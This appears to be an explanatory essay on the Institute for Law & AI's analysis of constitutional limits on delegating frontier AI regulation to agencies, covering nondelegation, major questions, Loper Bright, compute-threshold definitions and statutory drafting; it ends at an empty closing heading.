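# The Institute for Law &amp; AI on How Far Congress Can Delegate Frontier AI Regulation

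## The legal limits on giving an agency power to make rules

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) is an independent think tank that studies the legal problems artificial intelligence raises. According to its *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, it grew out of the Legal Priorities Project, which began at Harvard Law School in 2019 and looked for the most important subjects for legal research before settling on AI. LawAI now works mainly from Washington and from Cambridge, England, and one of its teams advises on American law and policy.

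The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) has repeatedly examined how much of the regulation of frontier models, the most advanced AI models, Congress may leave to an agency. LawAI (2026) describes a dilemma between regulating too early and waiting too long. One way to address this is to let an agency set and revise the details, but the Constitution limits how much Congress may delegate. LawAI discusses this conflict in several pieces from 2023 to 2026, all of which rely on case law that changed considerably over the same years.

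### Why agencies write rules

Congress usually passes a statute that sets a regulatory program's aim and leaves an agency to settle many of the details through regulations. These bind private parties as long as they stay within the statute. Congress has delegated in this way from the start. Justice Kavanaugh, concurring in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), pointed out that the First Congress ordered pensions for wounded soldiers under whatever regulations the President might direct, and let three officials grant patents for inventions they judged useful and important enough. He took the usual justification, that lawmaking involves "a host of details with which the national legislature cannot deal directly," from the two 1935 opinions in which the Court found that Congress had delegated too much.

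Fast-changing technology is another reason to delegate. A law might cover every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a cutoff known as a compute threshold. If that number stopped being a good indicator of what models can do, Congress would have to amend the law to change it, while an agency with the right powers could do so by issuing a new rule.

Suppose Congress told an agency to issue rules "necessary for the safe development of frontier models," and the agency required a license for every large training run. A developer could argue that Congress gave away too much power, that Congress never clearly gave the agency the power to license, or that the agency misread the term "frontier model." Courts have a separate test for each argument.

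### Nondelegation

Article I of the Constitution places "all legislative Powers" in Congress, and the Supreme Court has long held that Congress may not delegate them. Courts can strike down a statute under this rule, which is called the nondelegation doctrine. Carrying out any law takes some judgment about what it requires, so the dispute is over how much judgment Congress can leave to an agency. Since 1928 the Court has looked for an "intelligible principle" in the statute, meaning guidance that the agency has to follow.

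The Court restated the test in *Consumers' Research* on June 27, 2025, by a vote of 6–3. Justice Kagan, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Sotomayor, Kavanaugh, Barrett and Jackson, wrote that Congress must make clear both the general policy the agency is to pursue and the boundaries of its power, with standards definite enough for courts and the public to tell whether the agency has obeyed. Congress must give more guidance as the agency's power grows. An agency that only has to define "country elevators," a kind of grain store, needs little guidance, while one whose decisions affect the whole national economy needs much more. Rules on frontier AI could involve anything from a small power, such as requiring a handful of developers to fill in a reporting form, to a large one, such as licensing all advanced training.

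The case itself was about phone bills. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 makes interstate carriers pay into a Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress set neither a rate nor a cap. It told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect an amount "sufficient" for the purpose, and each quarter the FCC turns that into a percentage:

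contribution factor = the Fund's projected expenses ÷ the carriers' projected revenue

For the first quarter of 2022 the factor was 25.2%, so a carrier expecting $100 million in revenue owed $25.2 million. The nonprofit Consumers' Research argued that this was a tax, and that Congress must set a numerical limit on any tax it lets an agency raise. A federal appeals court ruled for the challengers, partly because a private company helps calculate the factor, but the Supreme Court reversed.

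Kagan rejected the demand for a number because a statute that let the FCC raise anything up to $5 trillion would satisfy the challengers without restraining anyone. The word "sufficient" sets both a minimum and a maximum. If you ask a friend for sufficient food for five people, 500 pizzas is too much. The money has to be sufficient for universal service, so the FCC could still raise the maximum whenever it wished if it were free to define that term as it liked. Kagan found that the statute's criteria prevent this. The FCC may generally subsidize a service only if it is essential to education, health or safety, if a substantial majority of residential customers already subscribe to it, and if it can reach people at affordable rates.

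The most important passage for technology law concerns the statute's description of universal service as an "evolving" level of service, which the FCC re-establishes from time to time as technology advances. The challengers read this as letting the agency redefine its own job. Kagan thought an evolving standard was almost inevitable, because a program that Congress had tied to a landline in every home would have become obsolete long ago. The FCC may change the list of services, but not the criteria for choosing them or the people they are meant for.

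A frontier AI statute could copy that structure by fixing the tests for coverage and letting an agency revise which models are covered. But the FCC's programs subsidize services that most people already have, and Kagan called them "decidedly ordinary." A court might well want more guidance from Congress before letting an agency forbid someone to build a new technology.

Still, the test has been lenient. The Court has found a violation only twice, both times in 1935. One provision let the President ban shipments of petroleum products with no criterion for when to do so. The other let him approve codes of competition for whole industries, with little guidance beyond a general aim of reviving the economy. The Court has upheld powers to set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health," to fix "just and reasonable" rates and to regulate broadcasting in the "public interest."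 Kagan noted that the Court relied on the rest of each statute to give those phrases a more specific meaning.

Kavanaugh joined her opinion in full but saw a serious problem with delegating to independent agencies, whose heads the President could at the time remove only for cause, because no elected official answers for such an agency's rules. He doubted that the FCC was one, since no statute protects its commissioners from removal. He suggested either making the heads of independent agencies removable at will or applying a stricter nondelegation test to those agencies, perhaps by sending proposed rules to Congress for approval. The Court has since chosen removal at will. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), decided on June 29, six justices overruled the 1935 precedent behind those job protections, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal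 Protections* (2026) explains. The ruling takes away much of the reason for a stricter test for these agencies.

Justice Gorsuch dissented in *Consumers' Research*, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. He argued that the statute failed even the ordinary test, because taxation is so great a power that Congress must set the rate or at least a cap. He noted that the Fund paid out about $2.29 billion in 1998 and $8.59 billion in 2024, nearly double after inflation. Kagan replied that 1998 was a start-up year and that contributions had risen since 1999 only from $7.4 billion to $8.4 billion in constant dollars.

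Another part of the dissent is more relevant to AI. Gorsuch argued that a phrase like "just and reasonable" has real content when an agency sets utility rates, because it has a long legal history there, but that in a new field it may be little more than an order to do good. AI safety is a very new field, so on this reasoning a bare duty to keep models "reasonably safe" would give a court almost nothing to enforce. Only three justices signed the dissent, but the majority agreed that context gives such phrases their meaning.

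Gorsuch prefers a different test, which he set out in his dissent in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). The plurality in that case had used a statute's statement of purpose to help find a limit on the Attorney General's power. Under Gorsuch's test, Congress itself must make the policy decisions that govern private conduct. The executive may then "fill up the details," find the facts on which a rule depends, or exercise powers it already partly holds, such as those over foreign affairs. In the licensing example, Congress would have to decide that developers need a license and on what grounds the agency may refuse one. The agency could work out the forms and the method for counting operations. A statute that let the agency decide whether licensing was a good idea would probably fail.

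That test has never commanded a majority, though Gorsuch keeps pressing for a change. In his *Slaughter* concurrence, he noted that the ruling moves the agencies' vast powers to the President without eliminating them, and he urged the Court to use both the nondelegation and the major questions doctrines, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*. Reason's *Here are some ways SCOTUS can constrain federal agencies* (2026) makes a similar case. A week before *Slaughter*, the Court passed up an opportunity to consider the limits on Congress's power when it declined to hear a challenge to the Environmental Protection Agency's climate authority (Clark, *Supreme Court rebuffs bid to curb EPA climate authority*, 2026).

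### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, a court asks whether Congress granted the power an agency claims, and it expects clear language in the statute when that power is vast. If the court does not find that language, it strikes down the agency's rule but leaves the statute in place.

The Court set out the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Congress had told the Environmental Protection Agency to determine the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants, and the agency read that phrase to allow a plan to shift the country's electricity away from coal. The words could be read that way, but the Court did not believe Congress would have made so large a decision in so vague a phrase. For similar reasons, it refused to read a workplace safety law as authorizing a vaccine mandate for 84 million people, or a power to "waive or modify" the rules of loan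 programs as authorizing the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt.

The latest major case is *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on February 20, 2026. President Trump had imposed tariffs on goods from almost everywhere under a 1977 emergency statute that lets the President "regulate … importation" when he declares certain foreign threats. By the time he lost, the government had collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

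Six justices held that the statute does not authorize tariffs, but for different reasons. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett applied the major questions doctrine. They noted that no President had used the statute for tariffs in half a century, that Congress's actual tariff laws use the word "duties" and set limits (one allows 15% for 150 days), and that the government itself estimated the stakes at trillions of dollars. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the doctrine unnecessary because ordinary interpretation led to the same result. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented. All three had joined major questions decisions before, but they would not apply the doctrine in foreign affairs. Thomas also wrote separately, and Gorsuch, who criticized his opinion, read it as letting Congress give the President most of its powers without limit.

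Three justices applied the doctrine, three did without it, and three accept it in domestic matters but not in this case. Even the three who applied it disagree about what it is. Gorsuch sees it as a rule that protects Congress's lawmaking power by requiring clear authority, while Barrett regards it as ordinary reading with attention to context and common sense.

Max Sarinsky, a New York University lawyer who co-wrote a brief in the case, looked for common ground among the justices in Notice & Comment's *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources*. He counts six justices, or at least five, for the view that the doctrine applies only when the claimed power is unheralded, would transform the agency's role, and has great economic and political significance. He also counts eight, or at least five, who side with Barrett on how it works. His six include three justices who, on his own reading, seem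 to reject the doctrine, and their reluctance to use it doesn't quite amount to support for his conditions. The Regulatory Review describes the doctrine as "more tenuous" after the decision, which seems fair because no majority opinion in the case adopted it.

For AI, much depends on which statute an agency relies on. An official who regulated frontier models under a decades-old trade or consumer law would be in much the same position as the President in *Learning Resources*. One who acted under a new statute written for frontier models would have a much stronger case, provided that the statute named the power being used. Calling the subject an emergency would not help, because Roberts refused to exempt emergency statutes. It is less certain whether invoking national security would help. Roberts rejected a foreign affairs exception for tariffs, over which the President has no peacetime power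 of his own, and said nothing definite about other fields.

Clear statutory language answers the major questions objection, but it does not cure a grant of power that is too broad, and it may even expose the grant to a nondelegation challenge. Gorsuch argued in his *Consumers' Research* dissent that when Congress gives up its power "clearly and unmistakably," no rule of interpretation can prevent this, and only the nondelegation doctrine is left.

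### *Loper Bright* and express delegation

For forty years courts followed *Chevron* (1984), which required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though an agency may still persuade them. Suppose a law covered "frontier models" without defining the term, and an agency thought the term included a retrained version of an older model. The agency would have to convince the court that this was the best reading, not just a reasonable one.

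Under *Loper Bright*, Congress may still expressly give an agency discretion, for instance by telling it to define a particular term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate." A court then checks that the grant is constitutional, determines its limits, and ensures that the agency made a reasoned decision within them. The agency may make any such decision, even if the judge would have chosen differently.

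*Consumers' Research* illustrates how courts now interpret the statute while the agency makes the policy choices left to it. The statute tells the FCC to "consider" several criteria, and since 1997 the agency had maintained that it must weigh them all but need not find each one met. Its lawyers told the Supreme Court that each one must be met. Kagan, citing *Loper Bright*, decided the question independently and held that each criterion was mandatory. Gorsuch called that rewriting the statute. The FCC could still decide whether to spend money on a deeper discount or on reaching more people.

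Kavanaugh thought courts should leave the intelligible principle test unchanged because the end of *Chevron* and the rise of the major questions doctrine already ease many of the worries about broad delegation. Someone drafting a frontier AI statute would need to take different precautions for each of the three tests.

| Test | When it applies | What the court does | What drafting helps |
|---|---|---|---|
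| Nondelegation | Congress grants an agency rulemaking power; a wider power needs more guidance | Upholds the grant or strikes it down | A stated policy, firm boundaries, and criteria a judge can check |
| Major questions | An agency claims a power of vast significance, especially a new one that would transform its role | Declines to find the power in vague words; the statute stands | Words that name the power, such as a power to license |
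| *Loper Bright* | The parties dispute what the statute means | Adopts the best reading, and leaves choices within an express grant to the agency | An open grant of discretion, such as a power to define "frontier model" within set limits |

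## Where the Institute finds the risk in narrow and broad grants

LawAI approaches delegation through one small part of a frontier AI statute, the definition of "frontier model," which determines who must comply. Its fullest discussion is in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper that appeared soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the most advanced models. Only three paragraphs of the paper cover the nondelegation doctrine. Most of it concerns what the definition should contain and who should write it. LawAI sees legal risk for Congress in giving an agency either too little freedom or too much.

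### Why LawAI wants an agency to write the definition

Congress can put a complete definition in the statute or leave part of it to an agency's rules. LawAI favors giving an agency a large role, because agencies can build expertise in narrow technical fields and can amend a rule more easily than Congress can amend a law. Only 27 bills became law in 2023 (Winter and Bullock 2026, *Radical Optionality*). But a statutory definition has more democratic legitimacy and is immune to several of the challenges that might defeat a rule. LawAI therefore likes the common arrangement in which Congress writes a general definition and an agency writes and updates a detailed one.

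The paper's historical example is the American export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s and early 2000s. The rules identified a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) it could perform. Ordinary commercial computers soon became so fast that the original threshold made little sense, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. Revising the threshold stopped helping once MTOPS itself was no longer a useful measure, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

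A cutoff based on training compute can also miss models it ought to cover, because better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same number of operations. At the time of LawAI's paper, the most capable models had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so a model above 10^26 would have gone beyond anything then available. Two years later, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many of them considerably fewer. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. Yet laws in California, New York and Illinois, and a bipartisan House draft from 2026, all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

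The word "most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov noted, in a LessWrong reply to backslashN's *Shortform* (2026), that Anthropic's statement is consistent with its Mythos and Fable models having used more. Even so, some very capable models probably fall outside the legal category that legislators created for them.

There is also disagreement over what a new cutoff should be. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10^25 operations for large developers, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because he thinks it trains models more efficiently than its rivals. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this cutoff could burden smaller developers and help the best-funded laboratories, according to EconoTimes'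 *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed cutoff. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figures unless he meant other companies' models. Laboratories usually keep their training figures secret, so a legislature that sets a cutoff in law is partly guessing.

An agency would face the same argument and might not settle it quickly. *Defining “Frontier AI”*, an earlier LawAI primer by Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023), cites estimates from several agencies that a rule takes from six months to more than four years. The Food and Drug Administration puts its average at 3.5 years. Minor updates may go faster, and agencies can skip some steps in an emergency. Still, the 10^26 cutoff lost much of its meaning in about two years. LawAI's case for agencies rests on their being faster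 than Congress, which doesn't mean they would be fast enough.

### When the grant is too narrow

Since *Loper Bright* ended *Chevron* deference, an agency that defines a statutory term without express permission has been in a weaker legal position. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* illustrates this with a dispute over motors.

The Energy Policy and Conservation Act lets the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors." The Act defines the term, but the definition doesn't settle every case. In 2010 the department issued its own definition, which covered motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. The National Electrical Manufacturers Association sued, arguing that a motor of more than 1 horsepower was too powerful to count as small, so the department had no authority over it. In 2011 a federal court applied the two steps of *Chevron*. It found the statute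 ambiguous about motors between 1 and 3 horsepower, found the department's reading reasonable, and upheld the rule.

A court would approach the same case differently today. The Act requires the department to prescribe testing requirements and efficiency standards, but it does not expressly authorize the department to define "small electric motor." The department could argue that the power to set requirements and standards implies the power to define the term. If the court disagreed, it would compare the department's definition with the manufacturers' and adopt whichever was more faithful to the statute. LawAI expects agencies to regulate more cautiously as a result.

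Shortly before the Court decided *Loper Bright*, Bullock (2024) discussed the motor case in *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* and suggested express delegation as the remedy. The Act could have given the department discretion to decide which motors to regulate, and Congress could likewise let an agency decide what counts as a "frontier model."

The difficulty is that Congress has to know in advance which powers to grant. Suppose a statute covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, much as an early draft of SB 1047 did. As algorithms improved, developers would need fewer operations to reach that level, and someone would have to work out the number for each year. If the statute gave no agency that job, developers could challenge any number an agency tried to enforce. If it did, the agency could keep lowering the number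 but might have no power to consider anything except compute.

That would be a serious limitation if compute became outdated as a measure, as MTOPS did. Kaplan discusses one possible replacement, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. He points out that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. An agency with power only over compute thresholds couldn't adopt this measure or a better one, however good the evidence for it.

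The final version of SB 1047 had a similar weakness. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute cutoff, but only the legislature could have changed the cost figure. Winter and Bullock cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a state-of-the-art reasoning model in January 2025. The final training run of its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. The agency could not have brought a model that cheap under the bill by lowering the compute cutoff.

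### When the grant is too broad

Congress could avoid these problems by letting an agency define "frontier model" however it thinks best. LawAI objects that unelected officials would then decide which models to regulate, and that a court might invoke the major questions or nondelegation doctrine.

Its main example concerns the major questions doctrine. A hypothetical statute requires a license for frontier models and directs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, to define and regularly update the "set of technical conditions" that make a model a frontier model. BIS starts with a compute threshold and revises it regularly. Ten years later, developers invent a new kind of system that reaches the most advanced capabilities with relatively little training compute. BIS adds a capability test to its definition, so the new systems also need a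 license. By then these systems are an important part of the economy, and a developer sues.

BIS would point out that Congress told it to update the conditions. A court "with deregulatory inclinations," as LawAI puts it, might reply that those words do not clearly authorize a new and larger licensing program based on less objective criteria. The agency would then lose even though Congress had written the grant broadly to keep the definition up to date. Critics of the major questions doctrine have made this complaint more generally. In her *West Virginia* dissent, Kagan argued that Congress had worded the Clean Air Act broadly so that scientific developments would not make it obsolete.

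The example is useful but doesn't seem to be a strong case for the developer. The tariffs in *Learning Resources* failed partly because no President had found such a power in the statute before. In LawAI's example, Congress created the licensing program and put BIS in charge of its coverage, so the agency would be applying an existing power to new systems. In the developer's favor, BIS would have used only compute for ten years, and "technical conditions" could plausibly mean things a developer can measure in advance. A developer can estimate its compute before a training run but generally can't measure a model's capabilities until afterwards, so if the license were for training, it wouldn't know whether it needed one until it had finished.

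LawAI's ten-year timeframe now looks too long. Kaplan's figures describe a milder version of the same change, which took about two years and came from ordinary improvements in algorithms rather than a new kind of system.

### How large the nondelegation risk is

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* concludes that the nondelegation doctrine in its current form has "little relevance" to efforts to define the term, because courts have accepted guidance as vague as an instruction to be generally fair and equitable and to carry out the statute's purposes.

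LawAI expects more risk if the Supreme Court adopts a stricter test, perhaps the one Gorsuch proposed in *Gundy*. A statute that let an agency define "frontier model" might then have to give the agency meaningful guidance on the definition. LawAI thinks such a requirement is most likely where the definition is a key part of an extremely significant regulatory scheme, because the guidance required depends on how much power the agency receives.

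Van Arsdale and Frazier reached much the same view in their primer, which LawAI's site dates to August 2023, although its suggested citation gives August 2024. They call the intelligible principle test "a lenient standard" in practice, report that some commentators expect the Court to tighten it, and consider a statute safer if it guides the agency's policy decisions in some detail. They think defining "frontier AI" could plausibly count as a major question in certain regulatory contexts, and they see a danger if an agency acts without authorization from Congress. They list no other legal challenges, so their primer leaves the impression that more specific instructions are simply better. The later paper adds that specific instructions may leave the agency without the power it needs when the technology changes.

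Both pieces mentioned a stricter nondelegation test only as a possibility. The Court had a clear opportunity to adopt one in *Consumers' Research* but kept the intelligible principle test. LawAI's larger risk depended on the Court adopting a stricter test, which seems unlikely to happen soon with six justices behind Kagan's opinion.

However, LawAI probably slightly underestimates how demanding the existing test is. It suggests that the need for Congress to give more guidance in more important schemes would matter if the Court changed course, but Kagan treats that requirement as current law. She also relied heavily on the criteria Congress had set for the FCC, so an open-ended power to define "frontier model" might already be vulnerable if nobody could train such a model without a license.

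### Accepting some constitutional cost

Christoph Winter, LawAI's director, and Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow there, favor flexibility. In their April 2026 essay, they recommend that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while quickly building up the staff, information and legal powers to regulate well if they ever have to. They assume that AI could cause a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution within ten years, that nobody knows what form it would take, and that a government needs years to prepare. If that is right, they argue, almost any public spending on preparation is justified, and the concern is harm to innovation.

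Letting an agency define "frontier model" is part of this preparation. The Institute concedes that it "can be constitutionally problematic" to give agencies unsupervised control over questions of immense economic and political significance. But it considers flexible rules worth some tradeoffs when a technology matters so much to national security. To reduce the problem, it would limit the scope of the delegated authority and make sure that agencies respond to oversight from Congress and the White House.

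Neither remedy is complete. Limiting the scope brings back the risk that the agency's authority won't cover new systems. Oversight makes officials more accountable, but a court applying the nondelegation doctrine looks for guidance in the statute, and later supervision can't supply it. Kavanaugh did worry about whether independent agencies are accountable to the President, but an office inside the Commerce Department, such as BIS, already is.

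Winter and Bullock also answer several objections in advance, including the concern that regulators given new powers will look for reasons to use them. They can't promise that this won't happen, but they think it short-sighted to keep regulators weak on purpose, and they note that reporting rules, whistleblower protections, model evaluations and better hiring give officials little power to abuse. That is convincing for those measures, but the list omits flexible definitions. The risk of letting an agency redefine "frontier model" depends on the duties that come with the label.

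The Institute concedes more on democratic legitimacy. Flexibility and public control often conflict, as when an agency skips the public comment period to act faster. The Institute considers legitimacy even more important for AI than elsewhere because powerful systems could upset the balance between the state and the individual. But it replies that an unprepared government may end up doing something much less democratic. It has in mind the prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, that Washington will suddenly take over the development of advanced AI in a project like the one that built the atomic bomb. The strength of this reply depends on how likely such a takeover is, and the Institute takes no position on that.

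The Institute worries most about deliberate abuse. A government might use its new capacity to entrench itself or punish its enemies, so the Institute left wider emergency powers out of its proposals. It cites a dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic, in which the government seemed to the Institute to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish a company over a contract negotiation. Yet people might want the government to have those same powers in a real emergency. The Institute admits there is no solution, but suggests a partial protection, which is for governments to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. It also argues that many useful measures, such as testing models well, make a government better at protecting people without making it much better at threatening them.

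### What the executive does without a statute

Bullock soon had another argument. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, or releasing them to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, as Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic responded that it could comply only by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Commerce dropped the requirement on June 30.

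The order came without warning in a secret letter, and its legal basis was uncertain. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, raises the basic question of whether a company "exports" anything when a foreign user sends a prompt to a model and receives a reply. Commerce was using an old power in a new way, as the President had done with tariffs, though a court might have been more willing to accept a national security justification for the order than for the tariffs.

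Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the result a de facto licensing regime. He objects that the government was caught by surprise, improvised with powers not designed for frontier AI, and gave the company no due process. He does not say whether the order was wise. Unless Congress acts, he expects the executive branch and the security agencies to keep handling serious risks case by case, at their own discretion. He thinks this approach will never be as effective or as democratically legitimate as a well-designed statute.

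This is a good answer to anyone who hopes to keep power from officials by refusing to delegate it. The government had required a license for access to two models without any new law from Congress, and a statute with clear limits might have left it less discretion. But a new statute would not automatically remove the existing export control powers, so Congress would have to restrict those too. Even then, an administration willing to stretch existing law might do the same with the new statute.

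Bullock doesn't want to rely on broad grants for everything. He praises the 2026 House draft for giving wide rulemaking authority to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models. The draft would have independent auditors assess how well developers control catastrophic risks, but it doesn't make clear what would happen to a developer whose precautions proved inadequate. CAISI might be able to fill that gap with a rule under its general authority. Bullock would much rather have Congress write the enforcement power into the statute, because courts have been skeptical of agencies that read their rulemaking powers broadly.

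## Drafting a grant of authority that can survive a challenge

LawAI's drafting advice is mostly about definitions. LawAI recommends that Congress explicitly authorize an agency to define and update a named term such as "frontier model," usually under a broad statutory definition. It offers much less on the goals, limits and findings a grant also needs, so a drafter has to take those from Supreme Court cases and other laws.

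### Definitions

Van Arsdale and Frazier give a simple example of express authorization. The federal pesticide statute defines "pest" to include any organism "the Administrator declares to be a pest," so a manufacturer can't argue that the Environmental Protection Agency has no power to add one. Another part of the statute limits this power to organisms that harm health or the environment.

Two earlier attempts to regulate advanced AI show how much the scope of such a power can vary. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 and revoked by President Trump in January 2025, began with a broad definition covering large, general models that performed well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The order then required the Commerce Department to set and update the "technical conditions" that would trigger a duty to report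 to the government. Until Commerce did so, the trigger was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

Commerce could have replaced compute with another measure. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, *Loper Bright* would probably not affect an agency acting under a statute with similar wording. The order also used the definition only to impose reporting duties, which would have made a broad power easier to defend. LawAI's ten-year hypothetical is harder to defend because it uses the same definition to require a license.

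The final version of California's SB 1047 would have delegated far less authority. The state agency could have changed only the compute thresholds, one for new models and one for retrained models. Only the legislature could have changed the cost floor of $100 million, or $10 million for retraining. If the agency issued no rule by the start of 2027, the bill's original thresholds would have applied until it did.

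That fallback is worth copying because it leaves the law with a definition even if the agency misses its deadline. The cost floor isn't worth copying, because it would have exempted cheap models such as DeepSeek's. LawAI pointed out that falling hardware prices might eventually exempt even models trained with much more than 10^26 operations. The floor could only narrow coverage, since the final bill required a model to meet both the compute and cost thresholds. An early draft instead used its second test to broaden coverage, by including any model that met the compute test *or* matched the performance of one that did.

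The European Union's AI Act falls between the two American texts. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in its top category, but the European Commission can also place a model below that threshold in the category based on listed criteria that include its size, benchmark results and number of users. The Commission can amend the threshold and add benchmarks as algorithms and hardware improve. It therefore has some power over the measure as well as the number, with guidance in the law on what to consider.

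Bullock has suggested another way to protect an agency's definitions. Congress could restore *Chevron* for selected provisions by passing a law that directs courts to accept a named agency's reasonable reading of a named clause. This would probably be valid, because *Loper Bright* rested on the Administrative Procedure Act, which Congress can change. But it would help only with ambiguous words, and it would do little against a major questions challenge, where courts had stopped deferring even before *Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron*. Bullock describes an express grant of discretion as the uncontroversial option, and it seems the better one, because a judge who dislikes deference has less to object to when Congress has given the agency a choice.

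### Goals, factors and limits

LawAI says little about the policy and boundaries that the nondelegation doctrine requires, only that a stricter Supreme Court might require "meaningful guidance" about the definition. The cases give a better idea of what would satisfy the doctrine.

*Gundy* concerned a 2006 sex offender registration law that let the Attorney General decide whether it applied to people convicted before it passed. Read alone, that provision put almost no limit on the Attorney General's discretion. Kagan's plurality opinion, for four justices, found a limit partly in the law's declared purpose of establishing a "comprehensive" national system, and concluded that the Attorney General had to register the earlier offenders as soon as feasible. Alito cast the fifth vote to uphold the law without adopting the plurality's reasoning. Gorsuch objected that the statute contained no such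 requirement.

The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 also had a declaration of policy, and a much longer one. Its goals included relieving unemployment, raising labor standards, making full use of industrial capacity, eliminating unfair competition and conserving natural resources. The Court found in *Panama Refining* that this list gave the President no guidance on when to ban oil shipments, and in *Schechter* that it would let him approve almost any code for almost any industry.

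The sex offender law's purpose favored one answer to the only question the Attorney General had to decide. The 1933 law's aims conflicted, so an official could justify almost any decision by choosing among them. A frontier AI statute "to promote innovation and protect the public" would have the same problem. If the statute instead told the agency to cover all models capable of causing a defined kind of disaster, and no others, a court could check whether the agency had followed that instruction.

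Listed factors can narrow the agency's judgment further, but how much they do so depends on the verb, as the dispute over "consider" in *Consumers' Research* showed. A drafter who wants a firm boundary should write that the agency may act "only if" a condition is met.

Congress can also limit the consequences of the agency's decision. Courts expect more guidance when the delegated power is greater, so a statute that lets an agency decide who must file a report can use a looser definition than one that lets it decide who may train a model. LawAI recommends, in general terms, limiting the scope of delegated authority. For a flexible definition, the most useful limit is probably a closed list of the duties it triggers.

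Procedures offer weaker protection. LawAI is mainly interested in speeding them up, and says Congress can set deadlines, shorten the public comment period, or excuse a rule from White House review, which typically adds several months. Van Arsdale and Frazier add that Congress can let an agency issue a rule first and take comments afterwards. These changes wouldn't seriously weaken a grant that has a clear goal. Nor would adding procedures save a grant that has no goal. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Court held that an agency can't cure an unlawful delegation by adopting limits of its own.

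Van Arsdale and Frazier explain that when an agency writes an outside technical standard into a rule, it has to name a particular version, so the rule doesn't change when the standard does. Congress has more freedom. It defined "drug" by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia, and it required the Consumer Product Safety Commission to incorporate future revisions of an industry toy standard into its rules. A similar approach for AI testing would keep the rules current, but it would also give some power to whoever writes the standard.

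Leaving the standard vague is a poor alternative. Illinois requires audits of frontier developers to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices," but gives no agency express power to define them. Bullock expects auditors, whom the developers pay, to compete by being lenient.

### Findings

Two kinds of findings matter here. Congress can make its own, usually at the start of a statute, to record the facts that led it to act. It can also require an agency to make findings before using a power. LawAI has written almost nothing about findings, and its papers on definitions discuss neither kind.

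Congressional findings mostly help with interpretation. If Congress recorded that frontier models could help people build biological weapons, and that training methods were changing too fast for a fixed threshold, an agency facing a major questions challenge could cite both findings to show that Congress knew how important the power was. But a finding in a preamble doesn't restrict the agency, so it does little against a nondelegation challenge.

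Required findings restrict an agency's discretion if they have some content. The oil provision in *Panama Refining* required no findings. The industrial code provision in *Schechter* required the President to find that a code would tend to carry out the policy of the Act, but the Court treated this finding as little more than an opinion that the code was a good idea.

*Touby v. United States* (1991) is the best model for AI because the problem was similar. Underground chemists were slightly altering illegal drugs to make new ones that no law yet covered, and the ordinary process for banning a drug took many months. Congress therefore let the Attorney General ban a drug temporarily if he found this "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety." He had to consider the drug's history and pattern of abuse, the scale of the abuse, and the risk to public health. He also had to give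 30 days' notice and consult the health secretary, and the drug had to meet the ordinary criteria for the most restricted class. A couple convicted of making a stimulant called "Euphoria" argued that Congress had given away the power to define a crime.

The Court unanimously upheld the law. It didn't decide whether criminal penalties require extra guidance, because the restrictions were specific enough either way. It also relied on defendants' ability to challenge a temporary ban at their own trial, which two justices, writing separately, called essential.

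### The Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act

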